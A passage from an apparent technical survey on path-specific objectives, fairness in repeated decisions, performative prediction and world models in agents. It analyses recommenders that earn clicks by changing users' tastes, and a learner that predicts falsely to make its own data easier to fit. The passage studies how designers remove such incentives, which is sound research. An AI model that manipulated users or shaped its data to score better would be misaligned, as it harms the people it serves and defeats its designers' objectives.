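|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Sport | Sport | Politics |
| Tails | Politics | Politics | Sport |

If the website assigns layouts at random, the results are the same in both models. Under each layout, half the users read about sport, half read about politics, and everybody clicks. Experiments that set the topic or the taste directly also give the same results in both models.

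The path-specific score of the new layout combines the topic a user reads about under the new layout with the taste they would have developed under the old one. The topic and taste always match in model 1, so the score is 1, and never match in model 2, so the score is 0.

The general formula for this graph shows what is missing. The score is

- the sum over w, w′ and z of E(U | W=w, Z=z) × P(Z=z | W=w′) × P(W(1)=w, W(0)=w′).

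Experiments supply the first two factors. The last factor is the probability that the same user would read about topic w under the new layout and w′ under the old one. Experiments can't supply this probability because they show how many users read about each topic under each layout, but not which users would switch topics.

The layout has no effect in model 1, but the problem also arises when the source has an effect in both models. Avin and colleagues prove their result with two such models, in which the source changes the witness. The witness equals 1 for two thirds of the population under one setting of the source and for one third under the other. In one model, switching from the first setting to the second raises the witness from 0 to 1 for a third of people and lowers it for the rest. In the other, the switch lowers it for a third and leaves it unchanged for everyone else. Every experiment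 gives the same results in both models, but the probability that the path-specific outcome is 0 is zero in the first and one sixth in the second.

### Drawing the delicate state separately

The formal definition of a path-specific objective uses the same noise for the new action and for the default. Farquhar and colleagues' practical methods, however, draw the delicate state from its distribution under the default. In the layout example, each user then gets a taste for sport or politics at random, whatever the user's coin shows. The topic matches the taste half the time, so the score is ½ in both models.

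This calculation, which uses separate draws, can be done with experimental data alone, but it measures a different quantity from the original definition. Under that definition, the default (the old layout) scores what it would actually earn, which is 1 here because its users click every time. With separate draws, it scores ½.

The difference can change the agent's decision. Suppose the new layout also contains a link that earns an extra 0.1 clicks per user.

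| Method | Score of old layout | Score of new layout | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original definition, model 1 | 1 | 1.1 | New |
| Original definition, model 2 | 1 | 0.1 | Old |
| Separate draws, either model | 0.5 | 0.6 | New |

If model 2 is true, an agent trained with separate draws chooses a layout that reverses every user's taste, while an agent trained on the original definition keeps the old layout.

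Even so, separate draws remove the incentive to control the delicate state, because the taste used in the score doesn't depend on the layout. The safety argument therefore requires weaker assumptions than the definition does.

### Replaying the noise in a simulator

In a simulator, the designers can calculate the original score. They run the default action, save every random draw and record how the delicate state develops. Then they run the new action with the same draws, but with the delicate state set to its recorded values. This is why Farquhar and colleagues describe the effect as identifiable in simulation.

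However, the simulator has to use the right noise structure, and matching the data well doesn't show that it does. A programmer fitting a simulator to the website's trial could write either model 1 or model 2. Both would predict every experiment perfectly, but replaying the noise would give a score of 1 in one model and 0 in the other.

Even a small programming detail can change the score. Suppose the program draws one extra random number under the new layout before it chooses the topic. If the designers restart the program from the same random seed, the later draws no longer match those under the old layout, so each user effectively gets a new coin and the score is ½.

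In a computer game, the program is the environment, so there is a correct answer about what would have happened otherwise. In a simulation of people, the link between what someone does under one layout and what they would have done under another is usually a guess. Such links are also usually guesses in a simulator that the agent has learned for itself. A later section discusses the other errors of learned simulators.

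### Assumptions across worlds

Mediation analysis usually assumes that the noise terms of different variables are independent. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) states this assumption for all the values that each variable would take under every setting of its causes. In the job-applicant example, it implies that the score a man would have had as a woman is independent of the rating the company would give him as a man with a given score.

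This is called a cross-world assumption because it connects what would happen to one person under two incompatible conditions. No experiment can test it directly, since nobody can be in both conditions at once. James Robins and the statistician Thomas Richardson have criticized such assumptions. Malinsky and colleagues point out that weaker causal models are enough for the inferences in their paper.

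For an agent that makes several decisions, independent noise terms are not enough to identify path-specific effects. Both layout models have independent noise terms, because the coin directly affects only the topic and the other variables have no noise. But the designers don't know how W(0) and W(1), two possible values of the same variable, are related.

They could assume that these values are independent too. This gives a third model, in which each user has one coin for the old layout and another for the new one, and a score of ½ is correct. But someone who reads about football under one layout would probably also read about it under the other, so independence is a strange assumption.

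A more plausible assumption may be that a new layout never pushes some users toward sport and others toward politics. Under this assumption, since equal numbers read about each topic under both layouts, nobody can have switched, and the score must be 1. It rules out model 2, but the data don't, so the designers need to know something about how layouts affect readers to justify it.

An agent chooses an action for a particular user based on what it observes, so it needs the effect for users like that one. Malinsky and colleagues show that when some variables are hidden, the path-specific effect for a group with a given characteristic may not be identifiable even if the average effect is. Their algorithm finds a formula for the group effect whenever one exists. They mention fairness as one use for it, since an auditor may want to limit an unfair effect within a particular group.

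### Redefining the effect

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes mediation without combining different worlds or intervening on the mediator, so that future randomized trials can test mediation claims. For example, a trial can use the nicotine patch from the first section to give people nicotine without smoke.

This suits software, because engineers can often divide an action into parts. If a new layout changes both the order of the articles and the size of the pictures, engineers can test each change separately. When different parts act through different paths, these tests measure something close to a path-specific effect, and no one needs to know how a user would behave in two worlds.

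The approach doesn't solve the recanting witness problem. Robins and his coauthors prove that their theory and the theory of nested counterfactuals remain closely linked unless there is a recanting witness. Splitting the action doesn't help in the layout example because, however many parts the engineers divide the layout into, every part affects both taste and clicks by way of the one topic that the user reads about.

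Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, redefine the effect so that it can be identified even when there is a recanting witness. They treat each arrow as a channel that carries information and send the new value of the source along only one path. Each variable on that path gets a second copy with fresh, independent noise, while the other arrows carry the values from the original world. The effect can be identified whenever the graph has no cycles and the original noise terms are independent.

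In the layout example, their definition gives ½ in both models, the same result as drawing the taste separately. It gives that calculation a clear meaning, but it defines a different quantity from the original definition, because drawing fresh noise leaves out whatever makes the same user behave similarly under both layouts.

Gong and Zhu also object that the usual criterion lets a researcher make an effect identifiable by leaving the witness out of the graph, which would make knowing less an advantage. In the layout example, a graph without the topic would have arrows from the layout to taste and clicks, and from taste to clicks. The standard formula for a direct effect would then give the new layout a score of 1, since everyone clicks whatever their taste. That score is wrong in model 2, because the coin still affects both taste and clicks. Omitting the topic turns the coin into a hidden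 common cause, so the standard formula no longer applies.

### Bounds

When the data don't determine an effect, they may still limit it to a range. In the layout example, the score is the probability that a user would read about the same topic under both layouts. Half the users read about each topic under each layout, so this probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the data don't narrow it at all.

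Suppose instead that 90% of users read about sport under the old layout and 80% under the new one. At least 70% must then read about sport under both, and at least 10% must switch. The new layout therefore scores between 0.7 and 0.9, while separate draws give 0.74. Since the old layout scores 1, the new layout is certainly better if its extra link earns more than 0.3 clicks, and certainly worse if the link earns less than 0.1. Between these values, the choice depends on how many users would switch.

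In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) show how to bound fairness measures from observational data when every variable has a limited number of categories. They represent each hidden cause by a finite number of states and prove that this loses no generality for the data or the chosen measure. Their algorithm then samples models that fit the data and reports the range of values they give for the measure.

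On the COMPAS data, they found that common causes of race and the risk score raised the chance of a high score for African-American defendants by 23 to 28 percentage points. Other ranges were much wider, including the one for age, which spanned about 42 points and which they considered too wide for any causal conclusion. Their graph, which they inferred partly with an algorithm, has no arrow from race to the score, so the direct effect of race was zero by construction. Nabi and Shpitser included this arrow and found a direct effect. Even a narrow range can therefore be misleading if the graph is wrong. The ranges also depend on the probabilities that the researchers assign to different models before they see the data.

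The method requires much more computation as the graph grows. When hidden causes connect all the variables, four binary variables require 17 hidden states, five require 33 and six require 65. By the same rule, 20 would require more than a million, and a recommender that chooses articles for a few weeks can easily involve more than 20 variables.

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, bound the share of people whom a treatment harms through each path. A treatment can help a person through one path and harm them through another. In one of their examples, nobody is worse off overall, but the direct path harms half the population and the path through the mediator harms the other half.

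To measure harm through the mediator, Yan and colleagues compare Y(1, M(1)) with Y(1, M(0)). They first estimate how each outcome is distributed, using the usual cross-world independence assumptions. These distributions still don't show which people have the lower outcome. If F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the shares of the two outcomes at or below t, the share of people for whom the first outcome is lower lies between

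- the largest value of F₁(t) − F₂(t), or 0 if this is negative, and
- 1 minus the largest value of F₂(t) − F₁(t), or 1 if that largest value is negative.

Yan and colleagues tighten the range by calculating it separately for people with different characteristics and then averaging.

They applied the method to an American experiment that offered low-income families housing vouchers to move to less poor neighborhoods. The outcome was adults' mental health, and the mediator was neighborhood poverty. They estimated that the vouchers harmed between 4% and 94% of people through the change in neighborhood poverty, and between 32% and 46% through other routes. The first range is too wide to be informative. The second is less alarming than it looks, because it includes any worsening, however small, and depends on the cross-world assumptions.

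The method covers one binary treatment and one mediator, with no recanting witness. It could help audit a single decision by a recommender, for example by estimating how many users a new layout harms by changing their tastes. Such an audit would still need a measure of harm that people accept. Neither method is ready to score every action while an agent trains.

### Training outside a simulator

Without a simulator, designers cannot rerun a user's responses with the same random noise. They can still estimate how the ordinary state and the reward respond to each action, then calculate the score using a value for the delicate state that they either draw separately or hold fixed. This is possible even when there is a recanting witness. Holding the delicate state fixed gives a version of the controlled effect from the first section.

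The main obstacle is finding the necessary combinations in the data. In the layout example, every user's taste matches the topic they read about, so ordinary data can't show what happens when the two differ. The experimental results that Avin and colleagues take as given would provide this information, but getting them would require an experiment that sets users' tastes. If the designers call tastes delicate because deliberate changes can do harm, they should not run that experiment.

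Sometimes other influences supply the missing combinations. A user may become interested in politics because of an election while the website keeps showing them sport. Such cases help only if these users otherwise respond like everyone else, an assumption that was also the problem with the artists in the weapons game.

The designers could also remove the recanting witness by choosing an objective that cuts only arrows leaving the current action. Suppose they cut the arrow from the article to the user's taste but keep the one from the article to loyalty. Experiments can then identify the effect if the noise terms are independent. But the agent can still gain by making users more loyal so that their later visits change their tastes.

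If the designers also cut the arrow to loyalty, they remove that route, and the agent gets credit only for the immediate reward. This is close to the training method in *MONA*. The resulting objective is much easier to estimate outside a simulator, but the recommender is no longer rewarded for building loyalty through good service, which the designers wanted to encourage.

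## Fairness constraints when decisions repeat and feed back

When a bank rejects a loan application, it changes its own future data. The applicant can't use the loan to build a credit record and may not apply again, and the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. The definitions of fair prediction in the first section leave out these effects because their graphs have no arrow leaving the prediction.

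The original fairness definitions assume a static predictor, and most fairness research still does. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) write in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that researchers have studied fairness mainly in supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. But a smaller literature on repeated decisions goes back to at least 2017, and part of it uses path-specific effects.

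### Learning a fair policy

*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) extended the fair-world method from predictions to policies. Its example is a child abuse hotline, where screeners decide whether to send a caseworker to a family. Race might affect this decision directly or through facts about the family that help predict abuse. It might also affect what happens later, such as whether the authorities take the child away.

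Unfairness in repeated decisions can come from two sources. Retrospective bias is already in the historical data, for example because earlier screeners discriminated. Prospective bias comes from the new decision rule, which can create a disparity even where the data had none.

Their graph starts with background facts X, the sensitive attribute S and the permitted mediators M, followed by K stages, each with a decision and an outcome (A₁, Y₁ through A_K, Y_K). Every variable may affect all later ones. An effect of S on a decision or on the final outcome counts as fair only if its path starts with the arrow from S to M. They calculate the unfair effect on the final outcome Y with the direct-effect formula from the first section, averaged over the background facts. Here the formula also covers indirect paths, such as race affecting the screener's decision, which then affects whether the child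 stays at home. The unfair effect on each decision has a similar formula, so there are K + 1 constraints.

Nabi and colleagues avoid constraining the models of decisions and outcomes, because the policymaker wants to choose decisions freely and can't control how outcomes arise. They estimate each effect by weighting people's recorded outcomes and decisions, using only a model of S given X and a model of M given S and X. They then adjust these two models until the estimated effects are zero. They state in Theorem 2 that the effects stay at zero under any later policy and any outcome mechanism, which would deal with both kinds of bias.

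The theorem seems too strong as stated. Suppose half of a population are men, there are no mediators, and every man gets an outcome of 3 and every woman 1. If q is the share of men according to the model of S, the weighted estimate of the effect is

- (0.5 × 3) / q − (0.5 × 1) / (1 − q).

The estimate is 2 with the correct q of 0.5 and zero with q = 0.75. But in a population that really was 75% male, each man would still get 2 more than he would have got as a woman. Changing how many people have an attribute doesn't change how it affects their outcomes, and no model of S or M can remove an effect that is part of the outcome mechanism.

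Restricting the policy's inputs provides more secure protection. Nabi and colleagues don't let the policy use the observed values of S or M, for the same reason that the 2018 method discarded the test score. The policy instead averages over these values or replaces them with draws from the constrained models. The first decision therefore can't respond to the family's race directly or through M, but a later decision can still respond to race if it uses an earlier outcome that race affected.

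The drawback is also the same, because the hotline would have to ignore a family's actual record on the points its designers considered a fair basis for decisions. Nabi and colleagues say that finding a general way to convert real observations into their fair versions without averaging or resampling is an open problem.

They used 5,000 simulated records with two decision points to measure the loss from the fairness constraint. The unfair effect on the outcome was 1.918, and they constrained it to between −0.1 and 0.1. They learned policies by Q-learning, which works backwards from the last decision to estimate the value of each action, and by value search, which compares whole policies within a chosen class.

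| Method | Expected outcome, unconstrained policy | Expected outcome, fair policy |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 7.219 | 6.104 |
| Value search | 7.622 | 6.272 |

The decisions in the simulated data led to an average outcome of 4.82, so the fair policies kept a little over half of the unconstrained policies' improvement.

They also applied the method to 5,278 defendants in the COMPAS data, but with a single decision, so this was not a test of repeated decisions. They treated a risk score of 7 or more as a decision to jail the defendant. The data contain no measure of how good a decision was, so they made one up: 1 for releasing somebody who doesn't reoffend, −1 for jailing anybody, and −θ for releasing somebody who does reoffend.

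For most values of θ, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in jailing rates without closing it, since race could still act through prior convictions. Both the fair and the unconstrained policy jailed fewer people than the real scores implied when θ was between 2 and 3, and more when θ was above 3. A policy can therefore satisfy the fairness constraint and still be much harsher on everyone, depending on the value of θ that the designers choose.

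### Performative prediction

Nabi and colleagues learn a policy from old data and stop there. If the bank or the hotline later retrains its model, the new data will partly reflect the model's own decisions. Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the distribution of the data they predict. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise once the model is in use, the aim is to minimize

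- the expected loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ).

θ appears twice, so a model can reduce its loss by fitting the data better or by producing data that are easier to fit. Suppose a bank predicts that a share θ of its borrowers will default and charges more interest when θ is higher, which causes more defaults. The true share is 0.1 + 0.5θ. If the bank starts with a prediction of 0.1, it observes 0.15, retrains, observes 0.175, and eventually settles at 0.2. The prediction is then correct, and its mean squared error is 0.16.

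If a bank predicted no defaults, the resulting low interest rate would keep defaults to one borrower in ten, and the bank's mean squared error would be only 0.10. Repeated retraining leads to the stable prediction of 0.2. A learner that accounts for its own influence instead predicts 0, which is false but improves its score. Borrowers also benefit here, but the objective does not require this.

### Long-term fairness as a path-specific effect

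A decision rule can ignore a sensitive attribute in every round and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose one group of loan applicants starts with a credit score of 60 and another with 50. The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 55, regardless of group. In each round, approved applicants repay and gain 10 points, while the other applicants' scores don't change. After three rounds the scores are 90 and 50, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 40.

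*Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) measures long-term fairness with a path-specific effect on a graph that extends over time. The sensitive attribute affects a person's initial features and may directly affect each decision. The features and the decision in one round determine the features in the next.

Their long-term measure compares the probability of a favorable decision at a chosen later time when the attribute changes along the paths through the features and earlier decisions. The direct arrows into the decisions keep the disadvantaged group's value throughout. To calculate one side of the comparison, the analyst

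1. draws initial features from the advantaged group,
2. lets the model decide as if the person belonged to the disadvantaged group,
3. updates the features according to that decision, and
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the chosen time.

The other side starts with features from the disadvantaged group. In the example, an applicant who starts at 60 gets a loan in the fourth round and one who starts at 50 doesn't, so the long-term effect is 1. If the lender lowered its threshold to 45, it would approve both in every round and the effect would be 0, although their scores would stay 10 points apart.

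Hu and Zhang's measure excludes paths through features that are a legitimate basis for decisions and that change only for reasons outside the system. They also define short-term fairness, which limits the attribute's effect on each decision within a single round, whether that effect is direct or passes through features that lenders can't justify using.

To represent deployment, they replace the decision's old equation with the new model. The model then determines both the later decisions and the features those decisions are based on, which makes this a performative problem. They turn the two fairness constraints into penalties and simulate how people's features would change under the current model. They then refit the model to the simulated data and repeat the process until the model stops changing.

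They tested the method on simulated bank loans over five rounds. For comparison, they trained one model with no fairness constraint, one for demographic parity (equal approval rates in both groups) and one for equal opportunity (equal approval rates among people who would repay).

| Model | Long-term gap, round 1 | Long-term gap, round 5 | Short-term gap, round 5 | Accuracy, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
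| No constraint | 0.058 | 0.340 | 0.174 | 91.7% |
| Demographic parity | 0.180 | 0.481 | 0.232 | 72.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.080 | 0.352 | 0.020 | 81.4% |
| Hu and Zhang | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 69.2% |

The equal-opportunity model is the most informative comparison because it had almost no short-term gap in any round, but its long-term gap more than quadrupled. Hu and Zhang's method nearly eliminated both gaps but was 22 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained model.

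The simulated task was easier than a real one because the method was given the true rule by which decisions changed people's finances. That rule also improved one group's finances by 1.0 per round and the other's by 0.2, whatever the lender did. Some of the growth in the long-term gap probably came from this built-in difference, which has no arrow in the paper's graph. Hu and Zhang also acknowledge that some sets of paths contain a recanting witness, and propose using bounds in those cases.

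Short-term and long-term fairness can conflict. To close the 10-point gap in the example, the lender has to help the lower-scoring group gain more than the other group. If it can't use group membership, it has to approve people with 50 points and reject people with 60, which no lender would do. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, report that Hu and colleagues found the same conflict in 2024: banning any direct effect of the attribute on decisions could prevent a system from removing the attribute's long-term effect.

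### Comparing people under the same past actions

*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies a fairness standard defined for individuals to repeated decisions. Its motivating example is PowerED, a trial with patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week a reinforcement learning system chose between a short automated call, a longer recorded call and a 20-minute call with a counselor, whose time was scarce.

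The system relied on what patients reported. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain. A system that does not adjust for this difference in reporting may give Hispanic patients fewer calls with a counselor, even if ethnicity is not one of its inputs.

Their definition compares a patient with the same patient in another group. It holds fixed the noise terms, as in ordinary counterfactual fairness, and also all the actions the patient has already received. A policy is fair if, every week, it gives each action the same probability in both cases.

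To do this, they estimate what each patient would have reported in every other group. Chiappa and Gillam correct a job applicant's test score in a similar way, but here each week's estimate builds on the last. Suppose a patient reports a pain level of 4, and the model predicts 5 for someone in her group with her history, so her noise term is −1. If the model predicts 7 for her counterfactual self in the other group, adding the same noise term gives a counterfactual report of 6. The policy receives the pair (4, 6). It would receive the same pair if she belonged to the other group, so it can't treat her differently.

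Wang and colleagues prove that if the process works the same way every week, the best policy based on these counterfactual histories needs only the current week's values. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can therefore find it.

Because the definition holds past actions fixed, it does not count the consequences of earlier discrimination as unfair. Suppose a lender once rejected a woman because of her sex, so her credit score stayed at 50, whereas a loan would have raised it to 60. A new lender approves anyone with a score of at least 55. The definition compares her with a male counterfactual self who received the same earlier rejection and so also has a score of 50. The new lender would reject both, so it is fair under this definition. But if she had been a man, the first lender would have approved her, her score would have risen to 60, and the new lender would have approved her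 too.

Wang and colleagues' definition excludes every path from the attribute through past actions, while Hu and Zhang's long-term measure includes paths through earlier decisions. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can undo a past action, and that if past actions were allowed to change, the standard would depend on whichever policy had collected the data.

They also describe a stricter definition that requires the same decision for every history of actions the person might have received. The second lender would have to treat the woman as it would have if she had received the first loan. This corrects for the earlier rejection, but the policy can no longer depend on which actions people actually received, so it achieves less.

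They tested their method on data from 207 PowerED patients over 12 weeks. They estimated how often a patient's treatment would change if the patient belonged to another group. For ethnicity, the figure was 39% when the policy used ethnicity, 21% when it didn't, and 16% with their correction. The correction barely reduced expected benefit, but there was little benefit to lose, since the corrected policy scored 56.93 and random choice scored 56.54.

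The method assumes that noise is added to a patient's state. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with the weaker assumption that people keep their rank. A patient whose pain report is at the 90th percentile for her group and history would also be at the 90th percentile if she belonged to the other group.

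On the PowERED data, the new method reduced the unfairness for ethnicity to 10%, compared with 18% for the 2025 method. For sex, it did slightly worse than the 2025 method (9% against 7%), and leaving sex out gave 6%. Nobody can observe what the patients would have reported if they had belonged to another group, so Zhang and colleagues calculated these figures using the new method's own estimates, which may favor the new method.

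### Separating a policy's effects from its environment

A gap between groups can grow because of a system's decisions or for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Lear and Zhang separate these causes by comparing the system's policy with a baseline that never gives anybody the treatment, such as a loan. They measure how much each person's qualifications improve over time and split the improvement into three parts:

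- the direct effect, which is what the decisions add immediately in each round
- the delayed effect, which comes from moving people into states where they improve more or less by themselves
- what they call the spurious effect, which is the improvement that would have happened under the baseline.

An imaginary policy separates the direct effect from the delayed one. Under it, people move from state to state as they do under the real policy, but each round's improvement is counted as if the lender had refused the loan.

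Suppose a loan adds 10 points to a credit score, and anyone who starts a round with at least 55 points also gains 2 points without help. A lender approves two applicants in each of two rounds.

| Part of the improvement | Applicant starting at 50 | Applicant starting at 60 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Delayed | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Without any loans | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 22 | 24 | 2 |

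The first loan moves the weaker applicant from 50 to 60, so they gain 2 extra points in the second round. If the two applicants represent their groups, the gap grows by 2 points, although the lender's decisions alone would have narrowed it. An auditor who saw only the total might blame the lender.

The baseline has the same role as the default action in a path-specific objective. A different baseline, such as approving everybody, would divide the same 24 points differently.

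Lear and Zhang use the decomposition to find out when short-term and long-term fairness are compatible. Their short-term standard is benefit fairness, under which people who would benefit equally from a treatment have the same chance of getting it. This standard makes the direct effects equal if both groups pass through states with the same mix of possible benefits. If one group more often reaches states where a loan is very beneficial, the standard leaves a difference in the direct effects, and removing that difference would violate benefit fairness.

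In their simulations of bank lending, they penalized differences in the groups' total improvement, which reduced the gap more than earlier methods did. Training changed the direct effect much more than the delayed one. A stronger penalty for violating benefit fairness also reduced the direct difference, as the theory suggests it should when the groups' possible benefits are similar. However, the stronger penalty tended to lower the bank's profit.

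### Decisions that change who applies

The simulations so far keep the same people in the process whatever the lender does. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator in which approvals encourage more applications and wealthier groups apply more often. It simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women using American income data, in which the men start out wealthier.

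In experiments, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm usually ended up approving almost everybody. A performative version, which accounts for how the population will respond to its policy, earned more in every comparison, and its results depended heavily on what the fairness penalty measured.

| Objective of the performative lender | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's wealth growth relative to women's |
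|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal approval of creditworthy applicants | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The penalty for unequal approval achieved very little, because the lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at similar rates and the penalty stopped affecting its decisions. But men applied about four times as often and received about four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at around 5–7% and then fell to 1.8% as women stopped applying.

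The penalty for unequal wealth kept working because the gap tended to reopen, but it reduced profit by about a third. This comparison uses approval rates and average wealth, not path-specific effects. Palit and colleagues also chose in advance the rule for how people respond. In their simulator, borrowers who default lose no wealth, whereas in Hu and Zhang's simulation a default damages the borrower's finances. This omission probably makes generous lending look better than it is.

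A real bank would also have trouble learning about people who don't apply or whom it rejects. Lee and colleagues suggest lending more readily to a group when the bank has too little data to judge it confidently. Random approvals could help the bank judge the group more accurately later, but the researchers acknowledge a legal difficulty, since two similar applicants may receive different decisions.

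### What still separates these systems from agents

These systems act repeatedly, plan ahead and change the people they make decisions about, but their fairness constraints still concern differences associated with a personal attribute. Even Lear and Zhang, who calculate the effects of a policy, do so to compare those effects between groups. A lender that persuaded men and women equally often to take out loans they would regret could satisfy all these constraints. So could a recommender that shifted both groups' preferences by the same amount.

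A path-specific objective instead addresses what the system gains by influencing people. The performative lender has an instrumental control incentive on who applies, because its decisions affect applications and applications affect its profit. Palit and colleagues want the lender to account for this influence, since a lender that can foresee people giving up may be able to prevent it. If its designers treated the willingness to apply as a delicate state, the lender would no longer gain by driving unprofitable applicants away, but it would also have no reason to win discouraged applicants back.

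The graph over time is also fixed before training begins. Hu and Zhang mention algorithms that can infer it from data, but their method takes the graph as given and repeats the same arrows in every round. A new policy changes how often people get loans and how their finances develop, but the variables and the possible paths between them stay the same. In all of these lending models, the lender can only approve or reject an applicant's loan.

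## The analyst's causal graph and the agent's own world model

A company that wants to remove the direct effect of sex from its ratings can use a formula that gives sex a weight of 0 and the test score a weight of 4. This cuts the direct path from sex to the rating in reality as well as in the analyst's graph, because the formula alone produces the rating and has no separate model of applicants in which sex could still matter.

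A recommender involves three causal models that can differ. The first is the real causal structure, including how articles change people. The second is the designers' graph, which determines the training score. The third is the agent's world model, which the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions and which may be explicit or implied by its behaviour.

| Causal model | Fair predictor | Recommender with a path-specific objective |
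|---|---|---|
| Reality | No direct path from sex to the prediction | Articles still change users' taste |
| Designers' graph | No direct path from sex to the prediction | No path from articles to taste |
| Whatever guides the system's choices | The formula, which has no such path | Depends on what the agent learned |

The designers of a predictor or an agent may draw the wrong causal graph. With an agent, they also need to know whether, after training, whatever guides its choices also leaves out the paths they cut from the graph.

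### Why capable agents need world models

A recommender might learn which articles do well without representing why. But Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent must learn a causal model of its environment to cope with a wide range of changes to it.

Their proof looks for the points at which an agent changes its decision. For example, suppose a loan earns 1 if the borrower is reliable and loses 3 otherwise, so lending pays as long as fewer than a quarter of applicants are unreliable. An observer tells the lender that, with probability q, a shock will make every applicant unreliable, and raises q until the lender stops lending. If this happens at q = 1/16, the normal share p of unreliable applicants satisfies

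- 1/16 + (15/16) × p = 1/4,

so p is 20%. The lender's decisions contain this number even if nobody can find it in the lender's code.

Richens and Everitt apply such changes to every variable and, in almost all environments, recover the causal graph of everything upstream of the utility and its probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss weak causal links.

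The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and does well under every change, and that its decision doesn't affect the utility by way of the environment. The second assumption holds for a predictor but not for a recommender whose articles earn clicks by changing people's taste. An agent has a control incentive on a delicate state only if its decision can affect the utility through that state, so the theorem doesn't cover the agents that path-specific objectives are for. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to these agents, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

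Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dropped the restriction and considered agents that can reach many goals in a single environment. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for every goal. Its choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability P, the chance that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. The error is at most

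- √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

To get the estimate, an observer gives the agent either-or goals. The agent can aim for an action to have a certain result at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches from one aim to the other shows roughly how likely the result is.

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for a transition that happens half the time and at most 0.015 for one that happens 1% of the time. The second limit is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can meet this standard without representing the rare transition at all. For example, if an article radicalizes one reader in a hundred, a capable recommender may not represent that effect.

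The competence requirement is less strict in practice than in the theorem. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered an accurate model when the average failure rate was low.

The result doesn't apply to myopic agents, which need to reach their goal with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. A recommender that pursues only the next click may therefore have no world model to recover.

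Even exact transition probabilities may not determine the causal relations among the variables in a state. If a user's taste and loyalty both change between two decisions, we generally can't tell from the probabilities whether the change in taste caused the change in loyalty or the reverse. Designers who want to protect taste but let the agent build loyalty need to know which caused the other. The weapons game raised a similar problem, since we couldn't tell from the data whether the player's skill or their ranking of the weapons led to the purchase.

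Three papers from 2026 extend these results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers environments that the agent can only partly observe, and agents that choose partly at random, provided their chance of success at each goal is more than half the best possible chance (δ < ½). It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

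*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes a limit on the agent's average shortfall across goals instead of requiring the agent to do well on every goal. The theorem then guarantees only that the average error is small, so individual transitions may still be badly wrong.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so people should check an agent's world model one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may need to know exactly what the checkout button does and very little about the rest of the site. For an agent that performs perfectly on goals of depth 9 about one transition, the paper's bound on the error is 0.05, while the 2025 bound for a transition with probability one half is 0.25. For transitions that don't pass this check, a model built from the agent's behaviour can fit that behaviour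 and still misdescribe the environment.

### What behaviour reveals about the model

These theorems mostly recover facts about the environment. To predict how an agent will act in a new environment, an observer needs to know the agent's own world model, which may differ from reality. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can learn about that model by watching the agent.

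They assume that the agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility in some structural causal model. They call the agent grounded in an environment if this internal model correctly predicts the results of every decision there. Formally, if M is the real model and M̂ the agent's,

- P(V | do(d)) is the same in M̂ and M for every decision d,

where V stands for all the variables. This is a strong assumption, but two grounded agents can still disagree about what would happen if something other than their decision changed.

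In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, Z, which is 1 for 40% of patients and 0 for the rest. Treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, and the AI has learned this correctly. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1 for all of them.

Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match on everything the observer has seen but differ on these patients. The table shows the share of all patients each treatment would help.

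| Patients | Model 1, treatment 0 | Model 1, treatment 1 | Model 2, treatment 0 | Model 2, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40% who had Z = 1 anyway | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| The other 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Everyone | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

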